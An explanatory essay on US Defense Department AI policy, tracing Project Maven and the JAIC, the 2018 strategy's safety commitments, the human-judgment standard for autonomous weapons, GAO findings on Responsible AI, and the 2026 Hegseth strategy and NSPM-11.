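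The budgets show more clearly that Project Maven and the JAIC were separate. In February 2020, Maven's team still had its own line in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's budget, with a request for $250 million (*Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Teams*, 2020). The JAIC's development money was in the Defense Information Systems Agency's budget (*Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*, 2019). In January 2022, the DoD Office of Inspector General sent its *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) to the chief of Maven's own team.

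Maven finally moved in 2022, four years after the memo, and most of its best-known work went to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery. The agency took over Maven's imagery work from the under secretary for intelligence, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's flagship AI effort, Project Maven, moves to NGA* (2022). The rest was to go to the JAIC's successor, the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, Inside Defense reported.

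The JAIC got Maven's director, many of its methods and some of its tools, but not its budget or control of the project, which was the Department's best-known AI effort. Officials did not publicly explain why the transfer failed, but an intelligence office with its own money had little reason to give up a working project to a small new center.

### Results against the promise of early savings

When Patrick Shanahan left in June 2019, the JAIC had released one early product of its own. Deasy said on 25 June that "version 1.0" of the H-60 algorithm had gone to Special Operations Command and that the team was working with the Army. That first version was probably a trial, since in July 2020 the JAIC listed the model's transfer to the 160th Regiment as a recent milestone.

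By the time Jack Shanahan retired in mid-2020, one regiment was using the engine model and, according to CrowdAI, the wildfire tool was in use in California. That spring the center had also built Project Salus, a dashboard that helped National Guard teams deal with panic buying and supply shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic. Deasy said it took only weeks. Jack Shanahan had told the Senate to allow the JAIC about a year to deliver something, and two years before asking whether it was changing the Department. The JAIC roughly met the first deadline, on a small scale.

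Patrick Shanahan had set a harder test, that projects should return money to their partners from the first day. Deasy claimed "early returns on investment" in September 2020 but gave no amount. He had promised defined criteria for return on investment, yet the JAIC's and Carnegie Mellon's accounts of the H-60 work contain no figures for money saved, breakdowns avoided or extra hours flown, so nobody outside the Department could tell whether the model had saved money. Cash savings were the wrong measure for disaster relief anyway, since the benefit would be protecting lives and property.

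Jack Shanahan told the senators that returns on AI take time to measure, and that routine office work might offer some of the largest and quickest gains. Yet he said the JAIC had not been focusing on office automation a couple of months earlier. By September 2020 it was delivering software that checked thousands of administrative documents for consistency and accuracy, but again there were no published savings.

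Patrick Shanahan's own example, ordering the right supplies, might not have produced quick savings either. Peter Highnam of DARPA told the senators in written answers that decades of research had produced well-established methods for managing inventory. He thought machine learning might improve forecasts of demand, but advised the Department to check first that it would be enough more accurate than the existing methods to justify any extra cost.

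## What Shanahan and the strategy said about AI safety

Patrick Shanahan's best-known statement on AI safety is half a sentence in the opening paragraph of the June 2018 memo. He wrote that the Department must pursue AI with "boldness and alacrity while ensuring strong commitment to military ethics and AI safety", a line Breaking Defense quoted. He also told the JAIC to help write rules and standards for AI, but he left their content to others.

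Shanahan's wish to watch prototypes fail in soldiers' hands and his later complaint about companies' "ethical qualms" only touch on AI safety. Neither shows how he would have chosen between an earlier delivery date and a longer test. He shares responsibility for the strategy's promises because he approved it, but the Department wrote the safety chapter, so it is poor evidence of his own opinions.

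Breaking Defense said there was "no doubt" that Shanahan wrote the line about safety with the Google dispute in mind. Larry Lewis of CNA thought that emphasizing ethics and safety would help the Department work with companies and universities. On 11 July, two weeks after the memo, the Defense Innovation Board met to discuss the JAIC and the Board's part in drafting AI principles. Covington (2018) also linked the drafting of those principles to Google's withdrawal from Maven. The promise of safety was therefore partly a way to win back suppliers. It could still be sincere, and the Department had a practical reason to keep it because it wanted outside engineers.

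### The safety chapter

In the published summary of the strategy, the Department of Defense committed itself to "both near- and long-term AI safety" without defining either. The measures it listed partly show what it meant. Most deal with faults that AI systems already had in 2018, such as accidents, vulnerability to hacking, unexpected behavior and bias. AI researchers often use "long-term safety" to mean preventing future systems, far more capable than today's, from pursuing goals nobody intended. The chapter does not mention that danger, though research into unexpected behavior might help with it.

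The Department promised to publish principles for military AI after consulting experts from universities, companies and other countries. It would also fund research on systems that are harder to break or deceive. An enemy can "spoof" an image classifier, for example, by painting a truck so that the software mistakes it for something else. The Department called stronger cybersecurity a precondition for using AI securely, because an intruder who can change a model's data or code does not need to fool it from outside.

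The strategy promised to consider "emergent effects", which arise when two or more systems interact. Suppose one program reroutes drones around storms, and another warns air defenses about aircraft that turn suddenly. Each could pass its own tests, but together they could still lead a crew to fire at a friendly drone. Testing for such effects quickly gets harder as systems are added. Ten systems make 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. Testers can't try them all, so they have to guess which ones matter.

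The Department also promised new testing methods and continued research into "explainable AI", which shows users the basis for a program's output. DARPA was already funding such research. The aim was for people to trust AI "appropriately", which includes trusting it less when it is less reliable. An analyst who learns that a program identified a missile launcher mainly from the shape of its shadow has a reason to look again. But a convincing explanation can be wrong, and then it makes the user more confident in a mistake.

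The Department planned to discuss AI safety with other militaries and argue for global guidelines to reduce the chance of accidents and miscalculation. It also hoped that AI would reduce civilian casualties by giving commanders a better picture of who was near a target. That is plausible for any single strike, but total harm also depends on the number of strikes. If AI halved the civilian harm per strike but allowed three times as many strikes, total harm would rise by half.

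### Human judgment and a human "in the loop"

The strategy's summary cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which requires designers to build such weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The summary does not promise to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each use of force, though readers sometimes interpret the strategy that way.

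Ashton Carter, an earlier deputy secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Its purpose was to make "unintended engagements" less likely. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the definition, which covers damage to people or objects that operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Possible causes include jamming, decoys and unexpected battlefield situations.

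A ship under missile attack shows the difference between the two standards. Suppose eight missiles are approaching and the crew has 20 seconds to stop them. If a sailor needs five seconds to check and approve each shot, the ship can fire at only four. With an automatic defense, the captain decides beforehand to switch the system on, limits it to fast objects coming from one direction, and has a sailor watch it and stop it if necessary. Nobody approves the individual shots, so no human is in the loop in the strict sense, but people still exercise judgment, mostly before the first shot. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* allows crews to use supervised weapons like this one to defend ships and bases against sudden attacks.

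The same settings would be much harder to defend for a drone that searches a town for vehicles over several hours. Civilians drive vehicles too, the situation can change after launch, and there is usually time to ask a person. What counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon, the target and the place. Because the standard is this flexible, it can be used for very different weapons, but a violation is hard to prove.

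Requiring a human in the loop doesn't guarantee much judgment either. An officer who approves one of a computer's suggested targets every ten seconds satisfies this stricter-sounding rule but checks almost nothing. Software that only suggests targets, as Maven's might, can also fall outside a policy written for weapons.

In 2023 the Department of Defense updated the directive. One official called the new version "a clarification, not a major change". It kept the standard of appropriate human judgment and made clearer which autonomous weapons need additional senior review before formal development and again before fielding.

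### Objections to the 2018 promises

The safety chapter contains almost nothing measurable. The Department said it would "consult", "consider" and "continue funding", but gave no dates, budgets or maximum error rates. RAND found the same lack of metrics in the strategy as a whole. One error rate could not suit both ordering spare parts and identifying targets, and the full strategy, which was classified, may have been more specific. But the Department could have named an office to approve tests, or set a date for the principles, without choosing any error rate.

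A harder question is whether the Department can be both fast and cautious. Elsewhere in the summary, it encouraged "failing quickly, early, and on a small scale". This is reasonable because a small trial with real users can reveal faults that a laboratory would miss, and the Department acknowledged that new technology brings "new forms of brittleness and error". Safe systems may also spread faster, because soldiers are more willing to use them.

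Small trials are much worse at finding rare faults. If a program makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 uses, a trial of 100 uses has about a 90 percent chance of showing no mistakes. Testers would need roughly 3,000 uses without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. That assumes conditions stay the same, and an enemy will try to change them. Failing fast is a reasonable way to develop a maintenance forecast, but for a weapon it can only be the first stage of testing.

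The third objection is that the JAIC chose disaster relief partly for its image. The Department hardly concealed this motive, writing in the summary that such projects would produce "inspiring AI technology that benefits society" and help train thousands of experts. Faster fire maps are useful whatever the reason for making them, and the same document discussed combat uses openly. The choice did have a drawback for safety, because the JAIC's first two projects, mapping fires and predicting engine trouble, involved no decisions to use force and so could not show how it would apply the standard of human judgment.

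### From principles to practice

Patrick Shanahan had left by the time the Department published the principles it had promised. The Defense Innovation Board approved its proposals in October 2019, and Secretary Mark Esper adopted five principles in February 2020. Under them, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. This means people remain answerable for what AI does, developers try to avoid unintended bias, and staff can find out how a system was built. Each system has a defined use and must pass tests for that use. People must also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

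The principles made some of the 2018 promises more definite. Under them, for example, a program built to find trucks in a desert needs new tests before anyone uses it in a city, because that is a different use. The principles still left each office to decide how much testing was enough.

In a memo of 26 May 2021, the deputy secretary reaffirmed the principles and repeated the strategy's phrase about "leading in military ethics and AI safety" (Department of Defense, 2021). The memo added six "tenets" for what the Department now called Responsible AI. According to GAO, the Department divided the work into 64 tasks, or "lines of effort", in 2022 and assigned them to its offices.

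By April 2026, 29 of the 64 were incomplete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's October report. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter. Officials blamed other priorities, including a set of tools for generative AI. Four parts of the Department told GAO they had run into problems during the gap, and that the council could have helped with them.

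The office was also short-staffed. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that it had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026. The office told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the rest while it reorganized. In August 2025, the Department had moved the office's parent, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, under the under secretary for research. The move restored a layer of management between that office, which had succeeded the JAIC, and the deputy secretary.

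GAO also surveyed officials working on 10 AI projects, including some for recognizing targets. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, which is not necessarily bad news, since checks are meant to find risks. More worryingly, four said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after its release. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and 10 cases cannot represent the 378 uses of AI that the Department had reported. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets came from a memo and were "not a department instruction". The Department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but it had done neither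 by 22 October.

The promise of international dialogue produced a clearer result. In February 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and 47 states had endorsed it by that November, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. China and Russia, the rivals named in the 2018 strategy, had not endorsed it, so it did little about the miscalculations that would be most dangerous.

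### The 2026 strategy and NSPM-11

In November 2023 the Department replaced the 2018 strategy with one that, in GAO's words, "builds upon and supersedes" it. Pete Hegseth, who now heads the Department, made a sharper change on 9 January 2026, when he issued its current AI strategy. In June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the military and the intelligence agencies.

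Patrick Shanahan had asked for both boldness and safety without ranking them. Hegseth put boldness first, writing in the Department of War's January strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it. Hegseth argues that more people could die if a rival adopts AI first than if the United States uses an imperfect system. That may be true of some systems, but it depends on how imperfect they are, and he gave no limit. He did order the kind of measurements that the 2018 strategy lacked. They cover how fast systems are deployed, how much people use them and how they affect missions, but not accidents.

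Hegseth treated testing, once a promise, as a possible obstacle. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas with "blockers" to remove, and created a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. He also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. Each new model can fail at tasks its predecessor did well, so testers would have to repeat much of their work for each release. In NSPM-11, Trump put more weight on testing. He called for "rigorous" security and functionality measures and gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for review. Program managers will have to choose between the two policies unless most of the testing can be fast and automatic.

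Of the 2018 strategy's safety commitments, research on dependable AI was kept most fully. Trump ordered agencies to give priority to technology that makes AI reliable, robust, "steerable" and "controllable". "Controllable" means that people can monitor and correct a system, which is close to the 2020 principle that AI should be governable. Explainable AI and the campaign for global military guidelines appear in neither Trump's order nor the January strategy. Trump mentioned operations that "minimize harm to civilians", but the January strategy has no counterpart to the 2018 promise on civilian casualties.

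Hegseth also changed the meaning of Responsible AI, which GAO describes as the Department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. He added that the Department must use models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without company rules that might limit lawful military uses. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services. Trump went further and told agencies to make sure that no company could disable or substantially change a system they rely on without the government's knowledge and approval.

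There is a serious case for removing companies' restrictions, because a supplier should not be able to switch off a military system in the middle of a war, and elected officials are more accountable than companies. But a lawful use can still be a bad idea if the software is not reliable enough for it. A company's restrictions could guard against such uses, and removing them leaves the Department's own testers with more responsibility for preventing them.

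Reactions to NSPM-11 differed. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the memorandum as a modernization of defense and intelligence institutions.

Of the 2018 commitments, the standard of human judgment has the least certain future. Trump gave the Department 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. He wanted the new version to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". He did not repeat the phrase about appropriate human judgment, although he criticized America's competitors for neglecting "appropriate human oversight". Respecting the chain of command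 overlaps with exercising human judgment but does not guarantee it. The chain identifies who is responsible for a strike, and a commander can be responsible for a strike that no person considered.

The update could also widen the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. This would close the gap that leaves targeting software outside the rules when a separate weapon does the firing. A broad definition might also cover ordinary mapping and planning tools and slow them down for little benefit. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the existing definitions instead.

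As of early December 2026, it was unclear whether the Department had issued the new directive. If it had not, the 2023 version and its standard of human judgment still applied. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).
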